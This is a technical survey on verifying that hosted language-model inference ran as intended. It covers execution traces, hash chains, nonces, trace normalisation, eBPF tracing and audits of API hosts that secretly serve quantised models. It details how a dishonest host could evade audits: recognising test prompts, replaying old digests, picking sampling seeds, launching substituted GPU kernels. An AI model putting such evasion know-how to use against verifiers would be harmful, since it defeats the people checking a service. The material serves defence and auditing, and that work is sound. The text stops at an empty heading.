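# Verifying Model Inference on Untrusted Cloud Hardware: Execution Traces, Digests and GPU Nondeterminism

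## Hosted inference and why its owner may need to check it

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. A large language model needs many GPUs (graphics processors, which do the model's arithmetic), and most organisations that use such a model rent the GPUs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2, so anyone with the hardware can serve it. The smallest deployment in the model's official guide, for 8-bit weights and a long context, uses 16 GPUs (Wu, Ying et al., *Ventor-QTest*, 2026). Companies that keep their weights private also use other companies' clouds. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI as well as through its own API, the interface to which programs send requests (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

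In each of these arrangements, someone claims that the server loaded the right weights, ran the right code and returned the resulting output, but others cannot watch the computation. One way to check the claim from outside is to keep an execution trace, an ordered record of events or intermediate values from the run, and condense it into an execution digest, a short hash that a verifier compares with the one it expects. This is difficult because the company that administers the machine could tamper with the record, and because machines working correctly do not always compute exactly the same numbers for the same request.

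### One request through a model server

When a model server such as vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, starts, it copies the model's weights from storage into GPU memory. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. Developers commonly publish them at 16 bits per number, but an operator can load a quantised version, with each number rounded to 8 or 4 bits. The quantised version takes less memory and often runs faster, but its outputs differ slightly.

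A chat request arrives as a list of messages. The server combines them into one text using a chat template, formatting code that comes with the model and marks where each speaker's turn begins. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with an integer, and the model receives only these integers.

The next stage is prefill, in which the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it will need later to relate new tokens to earlier text. The server stores these vectors in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the server uses these scores to pick one token. Decoding then runs the model on only that token, using the cached vectors for everything before it, and produces the scores for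 the next token. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 such passes, one after another.

Sampling is the step that picks the token. The server divides each score z by a temperature T and converts the results into probabilities, giving token i probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many servers also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Under "top-p" sampling, the server keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999.

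A decoding pass for one request uses little of the GPU's arithmetic capacity because most of the time goes into reading the weights from memory, so servers run many requests through the same pass. With continuous batching, the server admits new requests and releases finished ones between passes instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. Each client's request therefore shares the GPU with a mix of other clients' requests that changes from token to token, which can slightly alter the numerical results.

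"Kernel" has two meanings in this field. The operating-system kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which runs on the server's CPU and controls access to files, memory, the network and devices. A GPU kernel is a program launched on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication, and a single decoding pass can launch hundreds of them. "Kernel-level tracing" may refer to either. A trace from the operating-system kernel can show that the server process opened a certain weights file, while a trace of GPU kernels can show which arithmetic the server launched and in what order.

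### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and any change to the input gives an unrelated output. The SHA-256 hash of "hello", written in hexadecimal, begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct an input that produces a given hash. A company can therefore hash a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, keep the 32-byte hash, and later test whether a copy is identical.

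However, a hash doesn't show how much two files differ. A file with one flipped bit fails to match in the same way as an entirely different file. This is harmless when checking weights, since a correct copy has identical bits, but it is a serious problem when checking numbers that a GPU computes, because two correct runs may differ in the last digit.

### The parties and four kinds of trouble

Verifying hosted inference involves four roles. The host operator owns and administers the machines. The model provider owns the weights and wants them served as specified. The client sends requests and receives replies. The verifier checks the claim about what ran, and may be the model provider, a client or an outside auditor. One company can hold several of these roles.

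Much of the literature addresses a different risk, that the company selling the API is dishonest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an audit study from the University of California, Berkeley, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a user who pays for one model and may receive another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial sellers of access to well-known models. Only one of the 17 held a verifiable ICP registration, which Chinese websites need, and only one disclosed a corporate legal entity. The customer of such a seller sees only the replies and the bill. A model provider that rents machines can check more because it has the weights and can choose the serving software, although the host operator's administrators may be able to interfere with whatever it installs. The research on dishonest sellers is still relevant to the provider, because a host operator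 that controls the server can do most of what a dishonest seller can do.

What a verifier needs depends on the fault or attack it expects. In an honest configuration error, the host runs the intended weights with a wrong setting, template or library. A host that wants to save money may serve a quantised or smaller model to everyone. A covert adversary, as cryptographers use the term, cheats only where it expects to escape detection, for instance on a small share of requests or on those that do not look like an audit. A malicious administrator may alter the software, memory or logs whatever the risk, perhaps to change the model's answers or steal the weights. Wu and colleagues divide the behaviour of API vendors more finely, into five classes, and distinguish a vendor that quietly quantises from one whose pool of machines only occasionally uses a badly altered configuration.

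These cases can look the same from outside. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports an audit that identified models by their one-word answers. The audit identified one endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 as the older Kimi K2. That endpoint had answered with a median of three tokens and no reasoning, while other hosts of K2.5 reasoned on every call. When the auditors switched reasoning off at the other hosts, all three that gave one-word answers were also identified as Kimi K2. The test therefore could not distinguish K2.5 with reasoning switched off from K2 sold under the newer name.

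### Faults that nobody intended

After releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot AI encountered a version of this problem that did not involve deliberate cheating. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the model's performance was inconsistent across API vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company's tool for checking vendors focuses on tool calls. In a tool call, the model requests an action, such as a web search, in a structured format so that other software can carry it out.

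The tool replays a fixed set of prompts against a vendor's endpoint and compares each response with the one from Moonshot's own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation that uses half of the prompts (2,000), describes how the responses are scored. The main measure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the decision to call a tool, with the official API's decisions taken as correct. The threshold for acceptance is roughly 0.73. A separate measure is the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the declared format.

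vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running this test, shows how much a deployment's results can differ without anyone cheating. Moonshot's API completed 1,286 valid tool calls, while the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM version 0.11.0 completed 218. The largest cause was that vLLM, for security reasons, dropped any parameter that the chat template function did not explicitly declare, including the one that tells the template to open the assistant's turn. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. Another fault turned empty messages into stray characters in the prompt, and an overly strict parser rejected usable tool calls. After repairs, the F1 score was 83.57%, enough to pass the 0.73 threshold, and about 1,000 calls were valid, but 318 of the 1,325 attempted calls, almost a quarter, still failed validation.

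The weights were correct throughout, and a hash of the weights file would have matched, but the model received different token IDs. The engineer recommends inspecting the final token sequence as the only way to be certain in subtle cases. Moonshot's API also renames malformed identifiers in earlier tool calls, and its Enforcer component restricts the model to tools declared in the request. Neither function is part of the published weights, so a third party can run exactly what Moonshot published and still fall short of the official service.

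The company published a broader test suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its later model Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong decoding parameters explained a significant portion of the odd scores users had reported, and that a wide gap between third-party hosts and the official API remained. The suite first tests whether the host enforces settings such as temperature, then compares scores on image, mathematics, tool-calling and programming benchmarks. It includes the mathematics test because long outputs expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss; Moonshot's own API scores 98.4 on it. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

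Other open models show a similar spread. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scores, as listed by the software developer Simon Willison, were 93.3% at Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and several others, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI advertises highly compressed versions of open models, so its low score may reflect the product it sells. According to *Auto Exacto*, by OpenRouter, a company that routes requests among hosts, such variation peaks just after a model's launch, when inference engines still need patches for new templates and formats. A public set of prompts works well for finding faults like these, but it offers little protection against a host that tries to cheat, because the host can recognise the prompts.

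Serving faults can also escape a company that has the motive and means to find them. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and between August and early September 2025 it had three overlapping faults. One, starting on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users fared far worse than average. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

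On 25 August a misconfiguration was introduced on the TPU servers that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The remaining fault was in sampling on TPUs. The models computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. As a result, the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around this symptom in December 2024. When they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, they exposed another bug in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

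Anthropic reports that the behaviour of this last bug changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. Turning on tracing in a model server may therefore hide the fault. The company's benchmarks had missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Nothing in the account suggests that the weights were wrong. Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but a client has only the company's word for that.

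### Tests that see only outputs

The easiest way to check a host for accidental or deliberate faults would be a test that needs only its replies. Cai and colleagues tried the available methods against a host that quantises the model, mixes models or recognises audits.

Cai and colleagues began with text classifiers, which earlier work had trained to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one family with about 80%. They trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models to separate the original from its 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.65%, no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either, because they named their family or developer, which quantisation leaves unchanged. Questions about technical details such as parameter count succeeded less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction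 to claim another identity also made many of the simpler questions fail.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares distributions of replies. The function k(x, y) counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. For replies x and x′ from the API and y and y′ from a trusted reference, the squared discrepancy is E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and checks whether the original grouping gives an unusually large value. On smaller models the test detected full quantisation in fewer than 20% of trials. It did better on larger models, but when the host mixed in 20% of replies from the quantised model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the test's designed false-alarm rate.

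Substitution is harder to detect when the host does it on fewer requests. If a host uses a substitute model for a share ε of requests, the distribution of its replies moves only a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's. The squared discrepancy scales with ε², so at 20% substitution it is only 4% of what it would be at full substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls low rates of substitution the hard and economically relevant case, because the host still saves money while most replies stay genuine.

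Cai and colleagues note that the discrepancy between two deployments of the same model can be large, even when one is at a reputable host, so an honest operator may fail a test strict enough to catch a small substitution. They also compared greedy replies from several API services with replies they generated themselves from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The texts never matched exactly across 100 prompts, which they attribute to GPU nondeterminism and differences between the hosts' software.

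Quantisation was hard to detect from benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, at full precision and 77.84% with 8-bit weights. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the quantised version scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. A host can also refuse to disclose its temperature setting, which leaves an innocent explanation for a low score. Equal scores do not prove that two hosts provide the same service. Wu and colleagues measured how far seven hosted routes departed from a trusted reference and found little relation to GPQA accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks, however, success fell as exposure to routes with occasional severe departures grew. The sample is small, and Wu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

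Log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, gave the Berkeley group its strongest software signal. They differed slightly between GPU types and inference engines even in a controlled setting, and four of the eleven services in the group's March 2025 survey did not return them. The auditor also needs a copy of the model for comparison, so clients of a proprietary model cannot use the method, though the model's owner can.

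Later tests have improved on the text-only results. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit of a small Qwen model, prompts with many plausible answers exposed a 4-bit substitute in 42% of substituted queries (q = 0.42). The number of queries needed is ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests substituted and δ is the accepted chance of missing the fraud. If one request in ten is substituted, about 72 queries suffice for a δ of roughly 5%. On a prompt with few plausible answers, q was 0.06, barely above the false-positive rate of 0.05. Text can therefore reveal quantisation, despite what the classifier results alone might suggest, but detection depends heavily on the choice of prompt and model.

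That calculation depends on the host treating an auditor's queries like any others. A covert adversary can instead keep a list of known test prompts, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors who use only the listed prompts will not detect this, however many queries they make. Keeping the prompts secret delays the attack, but they leak or become familiar through repetition. Wu and colleagues point out that adding a fresh random element to a prompt only prevents the host from preparing an exact answer. The host can still read the request on arrival and guess its purpose. Even when a text-only test reveals a deviation, it cannot prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

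Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method they studied reliably audits a determined adversary. They look instead to hardware that protects a running program and signs a statement of what it loaded, as confidential virtual machines do. A record made inside the server has an advantage over sampled replies because it can cover ordinary traffic as well as test queries. If the host cannot forge the record, it gains nothing by recognising the auditor.

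## What "runs as intended" claims, and what an execution digest can show

A record made inside the server is useful only if the verifier knows which statement it should support. "The model ran as intended" contains at least five statements, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

1. The server loaded the right weights.
2. It loaded the right code, including the chat template, the sampling rule and their settings.
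3. That code then ran unaltered.
4. This output came from that run on this input.
5. Nothing else ran beside it.

### How each claim can fail alone

The host could load an earlier checkpoint of the model, saved before the final round of training. Its layers have the same sizes as the finished model's, so the correct code runs normally, but the client receives a reply computed with the wrong weights.

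A host can run the right weights and still change the service by changing the sampling rule. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the server picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. A host that lowered the temperature would compute the model's scores correctly but return a different mix of texts. Hashing the weights or the scores would not reveal this, because the server applies the temperature after the model computes the scores. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what a verifier must know to reproduce a model's numbers bit for bit, and explicitly excludes sampling settings such as temperature.

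A program can also run incorrectly when its file on disk is intact. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that reads a variable, "auth", to decide whether to enter a privileged branch. An attacker who exploits a memory error can set the variable to true, and the program then runs privileged code although none of its instructions have changed. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker overwrites stored return addresses so that the program executes fragments of its own code in an order the programmer didn't intend. Neither attack changes the hash of the program file.

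Model servers have similar weaknesses. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker may replace the weights in memory after a start-up check has measured them, or interfere with the router that chooses among several models on one machine. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who makes the CPU program launch a different GPU kernel from the intended one. The substitute is a legitimate, unmodified part of the application, so it passes an integrity check.

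Even when the model server runs correctly, the user may not receive the model's reply to the prompt they sent. A proxy on another machine might return a stored answer to an earlier question, or insert an instruction into the prompt before forwarding it.

Finally, the machine may do extra work. Cankaya considers an operator who adds unreported requests to a batch while still returning the correct reply to every reported request. Cankaya is concerned with an international agreement to restrain AI development, under which hidden computation would itself be a violation. A model provider would probably worry more about a second process that copies the weights.

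### Digests of files, events and values

A file digest is a hash of stored bytes, such as the weights, the program or the chat template. It bears on what the server loaded, but it is not strictly an execution digest, because nothing has to run to produce it. That is also why it is so stable. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for proving selected parts of an inference, reports that ten separate registrations of one configuration gave the same weight fingerprints. When the same model then answered the same input repeatedly on a GPU, 4 of 20 repeats produced different tokens.

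An event digest condenses an ordered list of things the program did, such as branches taken, files opened or GPU kernels launched. It gives evidence about whether the code ran unaltered, but it may contain little about the data the code worked on. A server using the earlier checkpoint can open a file of the same name and launch the same GPU kernels in the same order, so a digest of those events doesn't change. Abera and colleagues exclude a related attack from their scope, in which the attacker redirects a pointer so that a program following its normal path sends out a private key instead of the intended data.

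A value digest is a hash of numbers that the run computed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution trace" to mean a list of such numbers, the activation of every neuron in the network. A large model produces far too many activations to store, and Cankaya proposes hashing only one tensor (an array of numbers) from late in the computation, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long sequence. Almost everything earlier in the run feeds into that tensor, so using the wrong weights would change its hash. The hash would not reveal a process that only copies the weights, because nothing that process does affects the tensor.

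These digests therefore complement one another. A matching value digest is good evidence that the right weights produced particular scores, but if the digest covers nothing after the scores, the verifier still has to check the sampling code and the path from the chosen token to the client.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and nonces

The usual way to condense a list of events is a hash chain. Writing e_i for the i-th event, H for the hash function and || for joining two strings of bytes, the tracer computes

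h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

starting from an agreed value h_0. With SHA-256 the tracer needs to keep only the latest 32 bytes, however long the run. If anyone alters, removes or swaps earlier events, the final value changes. C-FLAT, the system that Abera and colleagues built, applies this rule to each branch of a program, with an identifier for the branch's location as the event. The hardware registers used in attestation extend their contents in the same way.

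The tracer must turn each event into bytes by a fixed rule. If it joins a file name and a number, "model1" followed by "2" gives the same bytes as "model" followed by "12". Fixed field lengths, or a length written before each field, remove the ambiguity. Tensors need an agreed number format, shape and element order. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on decentralised networks, hashes tensors in such a canonical layout.

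To build a Merkle tree, the tracer hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, two and one. In this example, someone who holds only the root can check that an entry belongs to the tree using that entry and three other hashes, one from each level below the root. For about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. The same check on a hash chain would require the preceding digest and every later event. Anchuri and colleagues use a Merkle tree to bind a server to its activations, so that a client can later ask for a few of them.

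Neither structure guarantees that the entries are true. A host that controls the tracer from the start can build a valid chain over invented events. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for an untrusted machine and claimed protection only for entries written before an attacker takes over the machine. Even that protection requires keeping a secret or an earlier digest out of the attacker's reach.

A host could also run the right model once, save the signed digest, replace the model and send the old digest whenever anyone asks. To prevent this replay attack, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and a protected component signs the digest together with the nonce. An old signature covers a different nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

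A new nonce doesn't prove that the measurement signed with it is new. *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, says that a measurement may be much older than the nonce. A later IETF draft, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), likewise says that a new nonce forces a new signature, but the signed measurements need not be newly collected. If a server hashed its weights at start-up last week, today's signature shows only that the weights were right then.

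One remedy is to put the nonce and the request at the start of the chain, as h_0 = H(nonce || request). Nobody can then compute the final digest before the verifier chooses the nonce, although a dishonest tracer could still feed old events into the new chain. The verifier also has to compute a new reference digest from the list of events instead of using a stored one.

In EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the verifier sends an operation, an input and a nonce, which connects the reply to its run. After the run, the hardware signs a report that contains the input, the output, the nonce and four flags. The flags record whether the requested operation started and finished, and whether any memory write or indirect function call broke the rules. One rule is that only the requested operation may write to the output area. If a proxy edits the reply afterwards, the reply will not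 match the signed output.

### Where the reference value comes from

A verifier can use a digest to check a run only if it has a reference value to compare the digest with. The verifier can calculate that value beforehand, take it from an earlier trusted run, or obtain it by recomputing the run. Anchuri and colleagues note that any scheme for verifying computation requires both sides to agree on what function the server should compute. When the check uses a digest, the reference value or the method for obtaining it represents that agreement.

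Calculation beforehand works well for files, both the weights and the server software.

Listing the valid digests in advance quickly becomes impractical when they cover execution events. In C-FLAT, the verifier maps the program's permitted branches, follows each possible path and stores its digest in a database. Abera and colleagues tested this on syringe-pump software with about 13,000 instructions. Even in small programs, loops multiply the valid digests. A loop with one two-way choice can take 2^20 paths, about a million, in 20 passes. C-FLAT limits the growth by measuring each loop separately and merging the result into the main chain when the loop exits. A language model's decoding loop may run 500 times for one reply and 80 for the next, and the verifier doesn't know the number in advance.

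Later systems give the verifier more than a hash. *OAT* (2018), also for embedded devices, measures one operation at a time and reports a trace of its branches together with a hash of its function returns. The verifier can follow the trace through the program instead of looking up a digest. *ReCFA* (2021) notes that listing all valid values of the data that determine a program's path is feasible for small devices but hard for complicated software, which includes model servers.

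EVOLVE avoids most of the problem by checking rules while the program runs. The verifier needs a reference hash for the firmware and the program. Beyond that, it only checks that all four flags equal one, whatever path the run took. However, the software must pass almost every memory write through a monitor. The average time per request rose by 7% for decision trees and by 113% for small neural networks, all on a CPU. The monitor cannot detect GPU writes, so the method does not yet extend to GPU inference.

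It is easier to take a reference from an earlier run, which Lindenmeier and colleagues mention as one of the standard choices, but the verifier has to know that the earlier run was correct. If someone had taken a reference from the vLLM server that dropped a template parameter for Kimi K2, every later run with the same fault would have matched. The earlier run must also have had the same input and, for value digests, the same numerical conditions.

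Such a reference is unusually durable under exact integer arithmetic, because the hash can stay the same across different hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same output hash on an Apple laptop processor and an AMD server processor, whether it ran on one core or all of them. OLMoE-1B-7B gave the same hash on six machines as on one. The hashes are specific to a build, however, and OLMoE's changed after the developers corrected a small constant in it.

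Recomputation can cover requests that nobody anticipated. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing proprietary models in which the service provider records tensors and hashes at intervals. The client's checking program repeats selected blocks of the computation in a protected environment. A matching hash shows only that the recorded data haven't changed since the provider hashed them. The provider could have hashed a wrong answer, so the program also compares the recorded numbers with its own.

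Whichever method the verifier uses, the host operator must not be able to choose or replace the reference. IETF's attestation architecture warns that an attacker who can modify reference values compromises the whole process. When the server is rented, the model provider should therefore calculate them on its own machines.

### Two requests in a different order

Even with an honest tracer and a good reference, concurrency can make event digests disagree. Suppose request A produces events A1 and A2, request B produces B1, and the server handles them on Monday in the order A1 B1 A2 and on Tuesday in the order A1 A2 B1. With s as the starting value, one global chain gives:

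- Monday: H(H(H(s || A1) || B1) || A2)
- Tuesday: H(H(H(s || A1) || A2) || B1)

The two digests are unrelated, although each request did the same thing on both days. Even two requests with ten events each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a global chain produces a different digest for each order.

If the tracer keeps a separate chain per request, A's digest is H(H(s || A1) || A2) and B's is H(s || B1) on both days. The verifier needs one reference per request, regardless of what else the server was doing. ReCFA outlines a similar arrangement for multithreaded programs, in which the tracer labels each event with its thread and reports each thread's sequence separately.

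In a model server, however, one scheduling thread may handle hundreds of requests, so the tracer has to get the request label from the server program, which is part of what the verifier wants to check. Some events also belong to several requests. When requests A and B share a decoding pass, the tracer could add each GPU kernel launch to both chains, but the launch settings may depend on the batch size, in which case A's digest would again depend on the other requests in the batch.

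Separate chains also discard the order of events across requests, which sometimes matters. Suppose A1 means that request A takes block 7 of the key-value cache for its own use, A2 that A releases the block, and B1 that request B takes the same block. Tuesday's order is correct, but on Monday B took the block while A was still using it, and one client's data may have entered another client's reply. The per-request digests are identical on both days.

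The chains for A and B also contain no evidence about a third request, C. A host could process C, withhold C's chain and submit correct digests for A and B.

A tracer can preserve the missing evidence by also keeping a global chain and sending the verifier the full list of events. The verifier recomputes the global chain from the list to check that nobody has altered the list since the tracer recorded it. It then sorts the events by request and compares each request's digest with its reference. The list keeps the original order for checks such as the one on block 7, and it includes C's events if the tracer observed them. But someone has to store and transmit the list, which can be much larger than a digest.

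Discarding execution order within one request is even riskier. *ENOLA* (2025), a system for microcontrollers, saves space by reporting how many times each block of code ran. Different paths can have the same counts, so the verifier has to search for a path that fits the counts. The search takes exponential time in the worst case, though ENOLA's other measurements usually rule out most candidates.

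Value digests can contain indirect evidence of other work. In Cankaya's experiments, adding requests to a batch often changed the low-order bits of the first request's results, but the content of the added requests never affected them. An operator who understated the batch size could therefore produce the wrong digest. Batch-invariant GPU kernels make value digests easier to compare, but they also remove this evidence of undeclared requests, because a request's result no longer depends on how many others share the pass.

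### What to leave out before hashing

Even a request run on its own rarely produces the same raw trace twice. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, number threads as they start them and stamp events with the time. The tracer or the verifier therefore has to normalise the trace by replacing or removing details that vary between correct runs.

The digest of a trace t is H(N(t)), where N is the normalising function. A verifier who accepts t also accepts every other trace t′ for which N(t′) = N(t). Normalisation is therefore safe only if none of those other traces breaks a claim the verifier cares about. In practice, one can check this by asking, for each field, what an attacker would gain by choosing its value freely.

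Most run-specific fields need a replacement that is stable across runs. A raw memory address, for example, is useless for comparing runs, but it identifies the code that ran. Lindenmeier and colleagues instead record a call's position relative to the start of its module, which stays the same wherever the module is loaded. The tracer should report any address outside every known module, since it may point to injected code.

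| Field in the raw trace | What to hash | What complete removal could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Memory address | Module hash and offset within the module | A jump to the wrong code |
| Thread number | The thread's role, such as "worker for GPU 0" | Work by an additional thread |
| Number of an open file | Path and hash of the contents | A different weights file |
| Clock time | Nothing, provided that the order remains | Delays caused by extra work |
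| Client's port number | Nothing | Little, if the request has its own identifier |
| Destination of an outgoing connection | The address or an approved name for it | A copy of the weights leaving the machine |
| Sampling seed | The seed | A reply selected from many attempts |
| GPU launch settings | The settings, or the result of checking them against a rule | A changed computation |

An execution digest should record file paths as well as the names of system calls, because a server opening its weights and an attacker opening a private key use the same call. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) argues that seccomp, a Linux mechanism that filters system calls, provides too little information about their meaning to separate expected from unexpected uses of the same call, such as access to different files. The digest should also cover each file's contents,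 since an administrator can put another file at the same path.

Times are safer to remove from the digest, because the chain preserves order without them and a nonce limits replay. But a pass that takes twice as long as usual may be a sign of undeclared work, so the tracer can keep the times in a separate signed record, and the verifier can check them against a range.

The sampling seed affects which tokens the server draws. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking inference despite numerical noise, relies on a seed that the server and verifier share, which makes the output nearly deterministic. If the host could choose the seed after seeing the prompt, it could try many seeds and keep the reply it preferred, and every attempt would pass recomputation. The verifier should therefore fix the seed in advance or derive it from the nonce.

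GPU launch settings, which determine how many threads run and which data each one processes, are harder to classify. They vary legitimately with the batch and the length of the text, but an attacker can also change them to alter a result. WarpGuard lists the permitted GPU kernels and settings for each place in the CPU program that launches GPU work. It identifies a kernel by hashing the offset and opcode of every instruction. If that opcode excludes the instruction's constants and registers, an attacker could alter a constant without changing the hash.

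Normalising is safest on the verifier's side, after the tracer has chained the raw events. If the rules later prove too permissive, the verifier can apply stricter ones to the same record, which would be impossible if the tracer had removed the relevant fields before hashing. However, raw traces are larger and may reveal clients' activity, so a deployment may have to normalise on the server. The normalising code then needs a reference hash, because a host that could edit the code could make any trace look correct.

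## Tracing a model server from the operating-system kernel

The file paths, thread numbers and network addresses in a raw trace come from the operating-system kernel. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which passes control to the kernel. A tracer at the boundary between the program and the kernel can record a model server's system calls without any change to the server's code.

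On Linux, such tracers usually use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator run small programs inside the operating-system kernel. eBPF began as a packet filter and now powers many monitoring and security tools, according to *AgentSight* (2025), which applies it to AI agents.

### How an eBPF program records an event

If a model provider wants a list of every file the server opens, an engineer can write a short program, usually in C, and compile it into eBPF bytecode, the instructions of a simple virtual machine. A privileged loader submits the bytecode to the operating-system kernel. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety checker then analyses the program without running it, and how a compiler translates accepted bytecode into machine code. The checker rejects a program that might, for example, access memory it has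 no right to. Linux developers call the checker the verifier, but it is unrelated to the verifier of a model server.

The loader attaches the program to a hook, a point at which the operating-system kernel will run it. One kind of hook is a tracepoint, which Linux developers placed at an event such as the start or end of a system call. An eBPF program can also attach to the operating-system kernel's internal functions, or to the security hooks where Linux decides whether to permit an operation.

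When the server calls openat, the system call for opening a file, the eBPF program runs immediately. It copies the process ID, thread ID, time and file name into a record and writes the record to a buffer. The server then continues, and a separate collector program reads the buffer. The eBPF program can also store information between events in tables called maps.

The safety checker limits how large and complex these programs can be. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes how ModelShield, a monitor that detects malicious models, works within those limits. ModelShield writes fixed-size records of raw arguments and leaves most of the decoding to the collector, but it has to capture some details immediately. A connect call passes only a pointer to the destination address, so ModelShield copies the address while the call is in progress. A read call identifies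 its file only by a number, the file descriptor, so ModelShield also keeps a map from descriptors to file paths, which it updates whenever the monitored program opens a file.

A record made at the start of a system call shows what the program requested but not whether the request succeeded, so a trace could list a weights file that the server tried to open but couldn't find. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tracer for AI agents, avoids this by waiting for the call to return. It records a read or write only if at least one byte was moved.

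### ptrace and probes on library functions

An older method is ptrace, the Linux interface that debuggers use. A monitoring process stops the traced program at each system call, inspects the arguments and lets it continue. This gives precise records, but every stop requires switching between two processes, which slows programs that make many calls. The traced program can also detect that a debugger is attached. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel and avoids both problems.

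Both methods produce records such as "read 4,096 bytes from descriptor 7", which don't show what the program was trying to do. A uprobe, or user-space probe, can supply that information. The kernel typically places a breakpoint at the start of a chosen function in a program or library and runs an eBPF program whenever the processor reaches it. A matching probe can run when the function returns. AgentSight uses uprobes on encrypted connections, where a well-placed probe can read the text before encryption or after decryption.

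In a model server, a uprobe could record the token IDs just before the model receives them. That would have exposed the template fault in vLLM's Kimi K2 test, where the weights were correct but the prompt was cut short. However, a uprobe depends on the name and argument layout of one function in one version of the software, so an update can break it. An attacker can also avoid it by including a copy of the function under another name. Avoiding the operating-system kernel is much harder, because the program needs it to reach a file or the network.

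Much of a model server is Python code, which is hard to trace with uprobes because one interpreter function may execute many different Python functions. ModelShield instead wraps the loading and inference functions of machine-learning frameworks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* argues against relying on monitors inside the framework, citing a vulnerability that let a model file use legitimate Keras code to turn off Keras's safe mode. ModelShield is less exposed to such tampering than a purely internal monitor because it uses the wrappers to label events but collects the events from the kernel.

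### What a trace of a model server contains

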